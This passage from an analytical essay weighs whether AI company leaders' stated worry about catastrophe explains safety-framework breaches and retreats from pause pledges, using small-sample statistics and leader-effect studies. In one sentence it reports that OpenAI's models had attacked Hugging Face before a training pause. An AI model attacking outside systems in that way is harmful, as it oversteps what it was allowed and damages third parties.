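Here $Y_i$ is company $i$'s breach rate, $L_i$ is its leader's view, the next four terms stand for funding, position, product mix and corporate form, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The model has six coefficients to estimate, counting the intercept $\beta_0$, and there are only six companies. That leaves 6 − 6 = 0 degrees of freedom, so there are no spare observations for checking the model. If the columns were all distinct, the formula would reproduce every company's breach rate exactly, but it would fit any other six numbers just as well. Because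 these columns duplicate one another, the analyst can shift weight among funding, position, products and form without changing the fit.

Comparing worried leaders with unworried ones, without controlling for confounders, recovers a few degrees of freedom. If leaders' views made no difference, all 20 ways of labeling three of the six companies "worried" would be equally likely. Only one of them gives the worried leaders the three lowest breach rates, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With five companies split two against three, there are 10 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.10. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that worry raises breach rates, doubles both minimum p-values.

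These are the results for a perfect pattern. They also assume that chance handed out the leaders, which is not how companies get them.

Nobody has published a full breach record for all five companies, so this example of the test uses the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores, which are only a rough stand-in for breach rates. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The three companies with worried leaders average 1.86 and the other two 1.67. Of the 10 ways to choose three of the five companies, five give an average at least as high as 1.86, so the p-value is 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference between the groups.

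Splitting the companies by corporate form gives a stronger result. It groups Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores, and yields a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible here. But splitting by funding, position or product mix produces the same groups, so all four factors get the same p-value, and an analyst who reported only one would be choosing it by preference.

Estimating the effects of worry and of being a specialist company together doesn't help either, because the answer then depends on who counts as Google's leader and whether xAI still counts as a specialist, and both are open to argument. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, when Hassabis still ran DeepMind and xAI had belonged to SpaceX for only four months. Fitting the five scores with an intercept and columns for worry and specialist status gives the following estimates.

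| Google's leader | xAI's classification | Estimated effect of a worried leader, in grade points |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai | Diversified | −1.0 |
| Hassabis | Diversified | 0.0 |
| Hassabis | Specialist | +0.7 |
| Pichai | Specialist | None, because the two columns are identical |

The −1.0 is xAI's score minus the average of Google's and Meta's, because xAI is the only company in that row with both a worried leader and a diversified business. An analyst could use the same five numbers to argue that worried leaders do harm, do nothing or do good.

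All these calculations also treat the companies as separate cases, but some are linked, and no coding can fix that. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Amodei's decisions therefore affect how much money Musk has, and so how much pressure xAI is under.

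### Why more breaches do not add companies

Counting breaches instead of companies makes the sample look more adequate than it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst finds 60 breaches, 10 at each of six companies, and rates each for severity. A regression with six coefficients would then have 60 observations.

But breaches at the same company resemble one another. The same people made the decisions, under the same policy and with the same budget. OpenAI's alleged failure to assign risk tiers to three releases, for example, may have been a single decision. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-company correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if breaches at one company are no more alike than breaches at different companies and 1 if they are all the same. The design effect is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance of an average. For $m$ breaches per company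 it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

if the correlation is 0.5. Dividing 60 by 5.5 leaves about 11 effective observations. Finding more breaches hardly helps. With 1,000 breaches at each company, the 6,000 observations would be worth about 12, and no number of breaches could push the figure past 12, which is the number of companies divided by the correlation.

Even 11 is too high when the question is about leaders, because a leader's view does not vary among breaches at the same company. A comparison of six companies in two groups has four degrees of freedom, however many breaches are recorded. To pass the usual 5% test, the difference between the groups must be about 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 2.0 times if the 60 breaches were independent. A longer record does make the estimate of each company's breach rate more precise, which is especially useful for comparing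 a company with its own past.

### Methods for a handful of cases

Political scientists and historians often have only a few countries or revolutions to compare, and they have methods for this that don't rely on averages. Most of these methods derive from two that John Stuart Mill described in 1843.

Mill's method of agreement looks for what cases with the same outcome have in common. Researchers call this a most-different comparison, since the cases should differ in everything except the outcome and its cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. They differ in leader, funding and corporate form, so none of those can be the one cause they share. But they all compete with one another, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed a common escape clause that lets a company apply its rules less strictly if competitors don't apply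 similar ones.

The method of agreement assumes that the outcome has only one cause, that the cause always produces it, and that the analyst has listed every candidate. All three assumptions are doubtful here. One company might weaken a pledge to please investors and another because its leader stopped believing in it. The comparison also lacks a company that kept such a pledge under the same competition. xAI doesn't qualify because it never promised to halt development.

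The method of difference compares two cases that have different outcomes but are alike in every relevant respect except one, and attributes the different outcomes to that exception. In practice, researchers use a most-similar pair, which matches on as much as possible. The inference depends on matching everything else that matters, and no two real companies match that closely. It also assumes that chance played no part, but a company can breach a commitment in a year when a nearly identical company happens not to.

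Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, drops Mill's assumption of a single cause. The analyst codes each condition as present or absent, lists every combination in a truth table, and looks for combinations that always occur with the outcome. For example, a worried leader might be enough to produce the outcome at a company with a public-benefit charter but make no difference elsewhere.

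The difficulty is the number of combinations. A worried leader and the four confounders make five conditions, and so $2^5 = 32$ combinations, of which the six companies fill three:

- a worried leader and a yes on the other four (Anthropic and OpenAI);
- a worried leader and a no on the other four (xAI);
- a no on all five (Google under Pichai, Meta and Microsoft).

If success means a grade of C or better, Anthropic and OpenAI succeed and xAI does not. Google and Meta have the same conditions but different outcomes, so something outside the table must matter too. If success required a C+, only Anthropic would succeed.

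The most useful comparison would be a company like Anthropic with a leader who dismisses catastrophe. None of the six fits, so an analyst using this method must guess how such a company would behave before judging whether worry about catastrophe affects what Anthropic and OpenAI do. The nearest real case is Mistral, a French AI company whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that warnings about extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". It came last in the institute's index, with 0.33. That score is consistent with worry improving a company's record, but Mistral also trails the leading developers, has an ordinary for-profit form and has published no safety framework. It is therefore a fourth combination of conditions and can't stand in for the missing company.

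### A worked pair: Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI are close to the best pair for testing the effect of a founder's worry about AI. Both develop AI inside a larger for-profit company with other sources of income, trail the leading developers, and answer to a founder who is hard to overrule. Each company also has a social network where it can distribute its models, and has published a safety framework. But their founders have expressed very different views of AI's risks. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", while Zuckerberg in 2024 described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks".

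In July 2026, xAI scored lower than Meta on the index, 0.65 to 1.32, though it should have scored higher if a founder's worry were the decisive difference. Meta was ahead or level in all six domains. The gap was wide in governance, where Meta got a D+ and xAI an F. Both got an F in existential safety, the domain closest to what Musk warns about.

This result depends on which edition of the index is used. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, xAI scored slightly higher, 1.17 to 1.10. An analyst using that edition would have drawn the opposite lesson from the same pair, although neither founder had changed his mind between editions. Some of the change may come from how the companies were measured. In 2026, for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, and the reviewers scored its whistleblowing policy on its answers from the year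 before.

Wang, Meta's other leader, warned in a paper he co-wrote before joining the company that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons. The institute finds that Meta has put more emphasis on catastrophic risk since its leadership reshuffle in 2025. If Wang is the leader who matters, both companies have a worried leader, and comparing them can't show whether a leader's worry makes a difference. Meta's improvement might even be evidence that worry helps.

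The companies also still differ in some of their incentives. xAI was founded in 2023 and spent most of its existence raising money from investors, while Meta has faced years of lawsuits, including one over children's safety that ended in a $375 million jury finding. Zuckerberg says that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm, and that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. This account clearly serves his interests, because it implies that nobody needs to regulate Meta. But if it is even partly true, Meta's legal exposure explains some of its lead, and Zuckerberg's opinions about extinction explain little of it.

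So the pair is weak evidence that a founder's worry does not outweigh everything else. It can't show whether xAI would have done better or worse under someone like Zuckerberg, because the companies differ in too many other ways.

### What one counterexample can do

Small samples are poor at measuring averages, but a single case can refute a universal claim. One such claim is that if a leader is seriously worried about catastrophe, the company will have good safety practices. Musk has been warning about AI since 2014. In September 2026 he was still saying that the danger was "very significant at this point", as Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, but his company got an F for safety.

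The scoring, if anything, favours leaders who talk about catastrophe, so it does not explain the grade. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that after its February 2025 draft, xAI promised a final safety framework by 10 May and missed that deadline too. Two months later it released its Grok 4 model without any safety reports, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

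Someone could defend the claim by arguing that Musk isn't really worried, but they would need a test of sincerity that doesn't depend on the company's conduct, such as whether the leader gave up money or control for the sake of safety before the record began. Musk has had commercial reasons to talk about danger, and Lawfare points out that in 2023 he warned of risks to civilisation while launching xAI as a more permissive alternative to existing models. But his warnings began nine years before xAI existed, so he can't have started them to sell its products.

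The Chinese developer Z.ai is a second counterexample. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and Z.ai got a D−. This counterexample is weaker than the first because a signature is less evidence of worry than a decade of warnings.

None of this refutes the more modest claim that concern helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worried leader raises a company's chance of earning at least a C from 40% to 70%. That would be a large effect, but among three companies with worried leaders, the chance that at least one falls short would still be $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. A failure like xAI's would be twice as likely if concern makes no difference (60%) as it would be if concern helps (30%), so it should halve the odds we give to the claim. The passing grades at Anthropic and OpenAI are each 1.75 times as likely if concern helps,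 so the three results together raise those odds by a factor of about 1.5. That factor is still too high, because Anthropic and OpenAI also share the funding, position, products and corporate form that might explain their grades.

A company with good safety practices under a leader who dismisses the danger would disprove the claim that concern is necessary. Google comes closest, with a C under Pichai, who said at the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. But a C is not an impressive grade, and Hassabis, who does worry about the danger, was running the AI unit when the institute awarded it.

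## Compare how companies with different leaders responded to the same pressure

Companies differ in so many ways that their overall records are hard to compare. Comparing how their records change avoids part of the problem, because whatever stays the same about a company can't by itself explain a change. In an invented example, company A's breach rate rises from 10% to 25% after a rival's release, and company B's rises from 30% to 45%. B still has the worse record, but both rates rose by 15 points, so the likely cause is something that affected both companies, such as the release. If A's rate had risen by only 5 points, something specific to one of the companies would have to explain the difference. It might be the leader, but it might also be A's larger cash reserve.

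This reasoning works only if the pressure was about equally strong at both companies and neither was simply copying the other. Both conditions are hard to meet in the real cases.

### Four companies loosen their promises to pause

The main example of convergence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from unilateral pauses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the finding is worth checking against the policies themselves.

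Google DeepMind softened its wording early. In May 2024, it wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols (Google DeepMind, 2024). By February 2025, it said only that its response "may involve" a hold (Google DeepMind, 2025). The *Frontier Safety Framework* of 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026) lets the company consider rivals when deciding whether a release is acceptable, on the grounds that Google's release probably adds little risk if other public models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations". For models that could help people do harm, the framework requires safeguards against misuse before an external release but not before further development, although security requirements still apply.

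OpenAI added its own exception on 15 April 2025. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception. But OpenAI retained a promise to "halt further development" of any model at its highest danger level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

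Anthropic's original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still firmly committed the company to pausing training in some circumstances. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

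Anthropic dropped its firm promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but the company adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. The policy's July update (2026) kept this approach.

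*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records Meta's earlier promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. Meta published a new framework on 7 April 2026, and the institute's reviewers concluded that Meta, too, had retreated from its commitment to pause.

The texts support the finding, but the four companies weakened their commitments by different amounts. In December 2025, METR still counted all four among the companies with conditions for halting development, even though Google and OpenAI had already loosened their wording. Anthropic and the other two companies gave up more than OpenAI, which attached strict conditions to its exception and still promises to halt at the Critical level.

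### Competition, imitation or shared advisers

If competition caused the retreat, we would expect companies to have dropped the promises that could put them behind rivals and kept the others. Anthropic's revision roughly fits this pattern. The company made its promise to delay conditional, but it still plans to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever its rivals do, and it added regular public reports on risk. Google's framework also fits, since its misuse safeguards restrict releases more than development.

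The companies' leaders also make similar arguments. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without action from regulators. This is weaker evidence than which commitments the companies kept and dropped, because a leader who no longer wants to pause could use competition as an excuse. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead offers a better test, because the company should keep that promise if rivals are the real obstacle.

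The dates fit imitation less well, at least if the other companies are supposed to have copied Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Google and OpenAI had loosened their wording about a year earlier. Anthropic's footnote may be older than both changes, since the company's change log mentions no such addition in 2025, so it might have influenced them. Meta and Google published their next versions 42 and 52 days after Anthropic's revision. They could have copied a clause in that time, but they probably began drafting before the revision appeared.

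The companies read one another's policies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credits Meta's with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Google's 2026 framework cites policy updates by Anthropic and OpenAI. These citations don't show that the companies copied the exceptions for competitors, but a company that wants to loosen a promise will find it easier once a respected rival has done so.

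The companies also share advisers. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks and released a template that any developer can use (METR, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared advice helps explain why the frameworks look alike, but it explains less about the retreat, because METR treats conditions for halting development as a standard element of a framework. A stronger case that shared advice contributed to the retreat would need evidence that the idea of making commitments depend on competitors passed from one company to the next through a particular person or document.

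Competition is the best supported of the three explanations, but imitation probably contributed, so the four retreats are weaker evidence than four independent decisions would be.

### A prediction from 2024

Hermle and Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024, when they argued that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate costly commitments. Those backers can take their resources to a competitor if a safety policy keeps a valuable model off the market. Hermle and Leicht added that no outsider could force a company to keep a promise it had written for itself. Safety policies therefore "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", in the words that Gallagher quotes.

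Much of the predicted outcome has occurred. Within two years, all four companies had loosened their pledges to pause, including the one with the strongest reputation for safety. Gallagher takes this as support for the whole argument, but there is less evidence for the proposed mechanism, pressure from investors and suppliers. Karnofsky and Kaplan, the Anthropic insiders she cites, describe pressure from competition and do not mention an investor or supplier who objected to the pledge. Investors may well care about competition, but Gallagher would need separate evidence that this led them to oppose the pledge.

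Other developments fit less well. The companies rewrote their frameworks instead of discarding them, and often made them longer. Hermle and Leicht thought public pressure would achieve little, and pointed out that Meta had no such policy and did not seem to suffer for it. Meta has since published one and replaced it. By August 2026, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. The pause must have been inconvenient, but it came only after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

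The prediction is also hard to test because it has no deadline and no measure of inconvenience. Once a company drops a promise, anyone can say that the promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic acted before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful developers continued. The company may have been avoiding a burden it saw coming, or its leaders may have changed their minds about whether pausing alone would do any good.

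Whether a leadership account predicted anything different depends on which account we choose. Meta's promise to stop development outlasted Anthropic's promise to pause by six weeks. This contradicts a simple account in which worried leaders keep burdensome promises longest, since Zuckerberg's Meta should then have retreated well before Amodei's Anthropic. In a subtler account, some worried leaders believe their company must stay at the front to make AI safer, so they might drop a unilateral pause because of their worry. Anthropic's own explanation follows this reasoning. The subtler account fits the facts, but it would also have fit if Anthropic had kept its promise, unless someone had established beforehand which kind of worried leader Amodei was.

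A calculation with invented figures shows how much the result depends on whether the companies influenced one another. Suppose there was an 80% chance that all four companies would loosen their pledges if the incentives account is right, and an independent 50% chance for each company if the leadership account is right. Under the leadership account, the probability that all four would do so is $0.5^4$, or about 6%, which makes the outcome about 13 times as likely under the incentives account. But if, under the leadership account, each company after the first had an 80% chance of following, the probability rises to $0.5 \times 0.8^3$, or about 26%, and the outcome is only about 3 times as likely under the incentives account. The second calculation is closer to the real situation, because the companies compete and read one another's policies.

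### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract in 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. xAI took nearly the opposite position and, according to the Future of Life Institute, committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints". Limits on how customers may use a model differ from promises about testing or pausing, but the dispute is a useful comparison because keeping the limits cost Anthropic money.

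Between 2024 and 2026, before the companies' responses diverged, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic's limits also allow a good deal of military work. When interviewers pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. So Anthropic and xAI were both willing to do military work but differed on the conditions.

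OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. Both wanted defence work, but so did Anthropic, so wanting it doesn't show how either company would answer a demand for unrestricted use. Classifying them requires knowing what terms the Pentagon offered each company and which ones each accepted. A company that won the same two limits in its contract would have behaved much like Anthropic, even if it kept the Pentagon as a customer and Anthropic did not.

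OpenAI is the most informative comparison because it matches Anthropic in funding, competitive position, product mix and corporate form. If OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic refused, those four factors could not explain the difference, and leadership would become a more likely explanation. The two companies would still not have faced identical pressure, because the Pentagon needed a replacement once Anthropic had refused. Another developer could then hope to win business from a rival, and might also have more power to bargain over limits.

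Refusing may also have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost others. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in spring 2026. A hypothetical contract worth $400 million a year would have been about 2% of that. xAI had more to lose because its parent, SpaceX, also sells rocket launches to the US military. An xAI chief executive with Amodei's views would have had to consider that business before refusing.

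Anthropic's staff may also have made refusal easier. A company whose founders left OpenAI over how to develop AI probably employs many people who would object to unrestricted military use, and losing them could hurt the company more than losing the contract. But Google DeepMind also faced employee dissent over military contracts and kept seeking them. Staff opinion alone therefore doesn't determine how a company responds, although a company of Google's size can replace people more easily.

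Anthropic's legal position probably helped less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal protection for turning down money, but so is OpenAI. The government can also do more to an AI developer than cancel a contract. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. The order may not have been punishment for the refusal, since similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, but it shows how much a developer could lose by antagonizing the government.

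The contrast between Anthropic and xAI is good evidence that something specific to the companies mattered, and it could well be their leaders. Musk and Amodei both warn of catastrophe from AI, so general worry about AI can't fully explain the difference. Their views on military use may matter more, but SpaceX's military business may too.

### New laws improve frameworks under every leader

Pressure can also push companies towards better frameworks. A law such as California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, is a common shock, meaning an event that affects all developers at about the same time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must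 also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Their leaders had very different views of catastrophic risk. Someone who looked at only one of the companies might have credited its leader with the improvement.

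The companies' policies on manipulation show the effect of law more closely. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers and said it would handle the subject through other policies. In May 2025, Anthropic judged that experts did not yet understand the risk from highly persuasive models well enough for the company to make commitments about it. Both companies later wrote separate frameworks to comply with the law, and those do cover harmful manipulation. The law almost certainly explains these additions. They can't be due to a change of leader, because Altman and Amodei were in charge throughout.

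It is less clear why the companies responded so readily. SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. One plausible reason is that publishing a fuller document takes few resources and delays no model. The improvements are correspondingly modest. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, welcomes the update's stronger security standard but calls its new governance section thin. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers also suggests that a company can write a fuller framework without following all of it.

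SB 53 may have encouraged companies to promise less. Once the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, a firm promise to pause could become a legal liability. This risk is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic weakened its voluntary framework, because it had already put its legal commitments in a separate document. A developer with only one framework would have more reason to worry about liability.

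These laws make it harder to credit a new leader with a company's improvement. Meta's April 2026 framework has provisions on loss of control, and it followed the reshuffle that brought in Wang, who worries about the subject. But other developers were expanding their frameworks in the same period without changing leaders, so an analyst should subtract their improvement from Meta's before crediting Wang.

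### What a shared retreat leaves to the leader

Even if competition made it likely that all four companies would loosen their pledges, it did not determine when or how. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions under the company's safety framework. These decision-makers could have waited longer, kept more of the original pledges or explained the changes differently.

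The order in which the companies weakened their commitments does not match how worried their leaders said they were about AI risk. Google and OpenAI loosened their wording first, then Anthropic dropped its pledge, and Meta followed. A leader may still have delayed the change at one of these companies. To detect that, an analyst would need to know when the pressure on each company became serious, because a company that changed late may only have come under pressure late.

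The sizes of the companies' retreats are difficult to compare because the companies started from different promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February revision the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic had promised more than its rivals, and xAI had no promise to halt development to abandon. Measuring only the size of the retreat would therefore favor companies that had promised little. It is fairer to also record which promises remain. OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical level, while Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors.

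How openly a company retreats from a commitment may reveal more about its leaders than the retreat itself. Anthropic called its revision a change and explained why it would no longer make the commitment alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disliked the loss of firm commitments but argued that breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. OpenAI described its exception in the post introducing its framework and promised to announce any use of it. Google changed "would" to "may", which is easy to miss without comparing the versions. Admitting a retreat may hurt a company's reputation, but it doesn't delay a model, so leaders under competitive pressure have more freedom over how openly to retreat than over whether to pause.

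## Learn from research on changes of leader in other organisations

When a company changes its leader, an analyst can compare its behaviour before and after. AI developers have had few such changes, but economists and political scientists have studied thousands in companies, governments and sports teams. Their results depend heavily on why the old leader left.

### Managers who move between companies

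If a manager has only ever worked at one company, no statistical method can fully separate the manager's influence from the company's. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, therefore followed managers who moved. In records of large American companies from 1969 to 1999, they found slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more companies. For each policy, such as borrowing or acquisitions, they estimated an equation that in simplified form is

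$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the policy of company $i$ in year $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the effect of anything that touched all companies that year, $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the company's permanent characteristics, and $X_{it}$ is its changing circumstances, such as its size. The term of interest is $\lambda_m$, the effect that manager $m$ has on policy at any company where he or she works.

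Adding the managers to the model raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for acquisitions. When a manager's first company carried one extra percentage point of debt, the manager's second company tended to carry about half a point extra.

The weakness is that companies choose their managers. A board that has decided to expand may hire someone known for buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that there is "no such thing as a random allocation of top executives", and did not present their results as causal effects. They checked the timing by pretending that each manager had joined the second company three years early. Policies barely changed in those three years, and shifted only once the manager arrived. But they noted that a board might wait for its new manager before carrying out an existing plan.

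Later work has left the size of these effects in dispute. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) again tracked managers as they moved between companies and found that they affect how exposed a company is to market-wide risk. But in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate the original study and found generally weaker effects. When they assigned managers' periods at their companies at random, the results were generally as strong as with the real data, so some of the apparent effect of managers' style must come from the method.

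Applying this design to safety commitments would require people who had led two AI developers while both had commitments in force.

### National leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked for departures that nobody had chosen. Between 1945 and 2000, 105 national leaders died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because the same unrest could lead to an assassination and damage the economy. They also dropped cases with too little data or with two deaths close together, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident. For each one, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after the death, excluding the year of the death.

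These deaths come close to a natural experiment, in which events assign the treatment more or less at random. Sieweke and Santoni (2020), in *Natural Experiments in Leadership Research*, explain that the people or organisations affected should not know about the treatment in advance, or have any incentive or ability to select themselves into it. Unlike a resignation after a bad year, a fatal heart attack usually meets that standard.

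Growth varies from year to year anyway, so Jones and Olken asked whether it changed more around deaths than chance would predict. The expected ratio of the actual variance to the chance variance is

$$J = 1 + \frac{T\theta^2(1-\rho)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $T$ is the number of years on each side, $\sigma$ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, $\theta$ is the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If leaders make no difference, $\theta$ is zero and $J$ is 1. Jones and Olken found a $J$ of 1.31. With five years on each side, a $\sigma$ of 6 percentage points and no correlation between successive leaders, this gives a $\theta$ of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is very large.

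Growth rose after some leaders died and fell after others. In China it averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death, but across all 57 deaths the average change was close to zero. A study that measured only the average change would have found no effect. The same could happen with AI developers if some new leaders reduce breaches and others increase them.

The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was stronger where no legislature or political party could restrain the leader.

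A low $J$ does not prove that leaders are interchangeable, because $\rho$, the correlation between successive leaders, might be high. If $\rho$ were 0.8 instead of zero, the same $\theta$ would produce a $J$ of only about 1.06, which would be very hard to distinguish from 1. This could easily happen in business, where companies often promote a deputy who thinks like the departing chief executive.

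### When the board chooses the successor

The result that matters most for AI developers comes from *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), which divided chief executives' departures by cause. Company policies changed no more than usual after departures unrelated to the company's situation, but the changes were abnormally large after other departures, including those that boards had brought about. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011) reproduces the researchers' summary of an earlier version, which covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007. That version counted deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements as unrelated departures, and found no significant sign of abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after them.

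Endogenous turnover is a change of leader caused by the company's performance or by a wish to change its policy. It makes a leader's effect hard to isolate, because a policy shift after the change may reflect what the board wanted, and the board might have obtained much of that shift without replacing anyone. In an invented example, a company breaches six commitments a year, its board decides to stop this and replaces the chief executive, and breaches fall to two. If the old chief executive would have cut them to four under the same orders, only two of the four fewer breaches are due to the new leader, and the other two are due to the board's change of mind.

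Fee and colleagues found that policy changes after endogenous departures were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. They took this to suggest that chief executives' styles have real effects, which boards anticipate when they choose. With many candidates, the board can find someone whose own inclinations fit its plan. If any competent manager would have carried out the plan equally well, having more candidates should have made little difference.

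This reading can also explain why little changed after chief executives died. A board that was content with the previous one will look for someone similar, so $\rho$ is high. The argument from the candidate pool is suggestive but inconclusive, since companies with many potential candidates may differ in other ways, such as being in fast-changing industries.

Both readings have the same consequence for a breach record. When a board replaces a leader to change policy, the analyst should look for evidence of what the board wanted before it named the successor, such as minutes or instructions to the outgoing leader. It also helps to know who else the board considered. If every candidate on the shortlist had promised to release models faster, the choice among them probably mattered less than the board's decision to speed up.

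### Shuffle the terms of office

Waiting for chance departures leaves few cases to study. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every change of leader and asks whether outcomes follow leaders' terms more closely than they would by luck. It has four steps:

1. Regress the outcome on the leaders, which means predicting each year's outcome from the average under whoever was in charge, and record the fit, $r^2$.
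2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each company or country, keeping each leader's term in one block of the original length.
3. Run the regression again with the shuffled terms and record the new fit.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled terms fit at least as well as the real ones. That share is the p-value.

In an invented example, leader A runs a company for two years, with breach rates of 10% and 12%, and then leader B runs it for one year, with a rate of 30%. Predicting A's years from A's average of 11% leaves errors of one point each, and B's single year fits perfectly, so $r^2$ is 0.99. The only other order puts B in the first year and A in the last two. A's average would then be 21%, with errors of nine points each, and $r^2$ would fall to 0.33. The real order fits better, as it should if the leaders differ. But with only two possible orders, the real one would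 fit better half the time by luck.

Now suppose the breach rate had climbed steadily, from 10% to 20% to 30%. Both orders would fit equally well, and the test would rightly find no evidence that the leaders differed. Keeping each term in one block matters because conditions in one year tend to carry over into the next, so any unbroken run of years will look distinctive, whoever is in charge.

An analyst who looks only at how well a model fits the data can credit leaders with too much. Berry and Fowler predicted changes in local employment from who was mayor in American cities, and the mayors appeared to explain 61% of the variation. When the researchers shuffled the terms, so that the mayors' names corresponded to arbitrary stretches of time, the names still "explained" 61% on average (p = 0.43).

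For world leaders, the test found an effect on economic growth. The fit was 0.275 with the leaders' actual terms and averaged 0.244 with shuffled ones, and only three of 1,000 shuffles fit better than the actual order (P = 0.003). Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. This implies that a leader one standard deviation above average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found by studying leaders' deaths.

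The results for chief executives were much weaker. Berry and Fowler used data from 1970 onward on nearly 600 large American companies, and tested nine outcomes that Bertrand and Schoar had also studied.

| Outcome | Fit with actual terms | Average fit with shuffled terms | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.681 |
| Investment | 0.126 | 0.136 | 0.734 |
| Cash holdings | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
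| Interest coverage | 0.269 | 0.203 | 0.129 |
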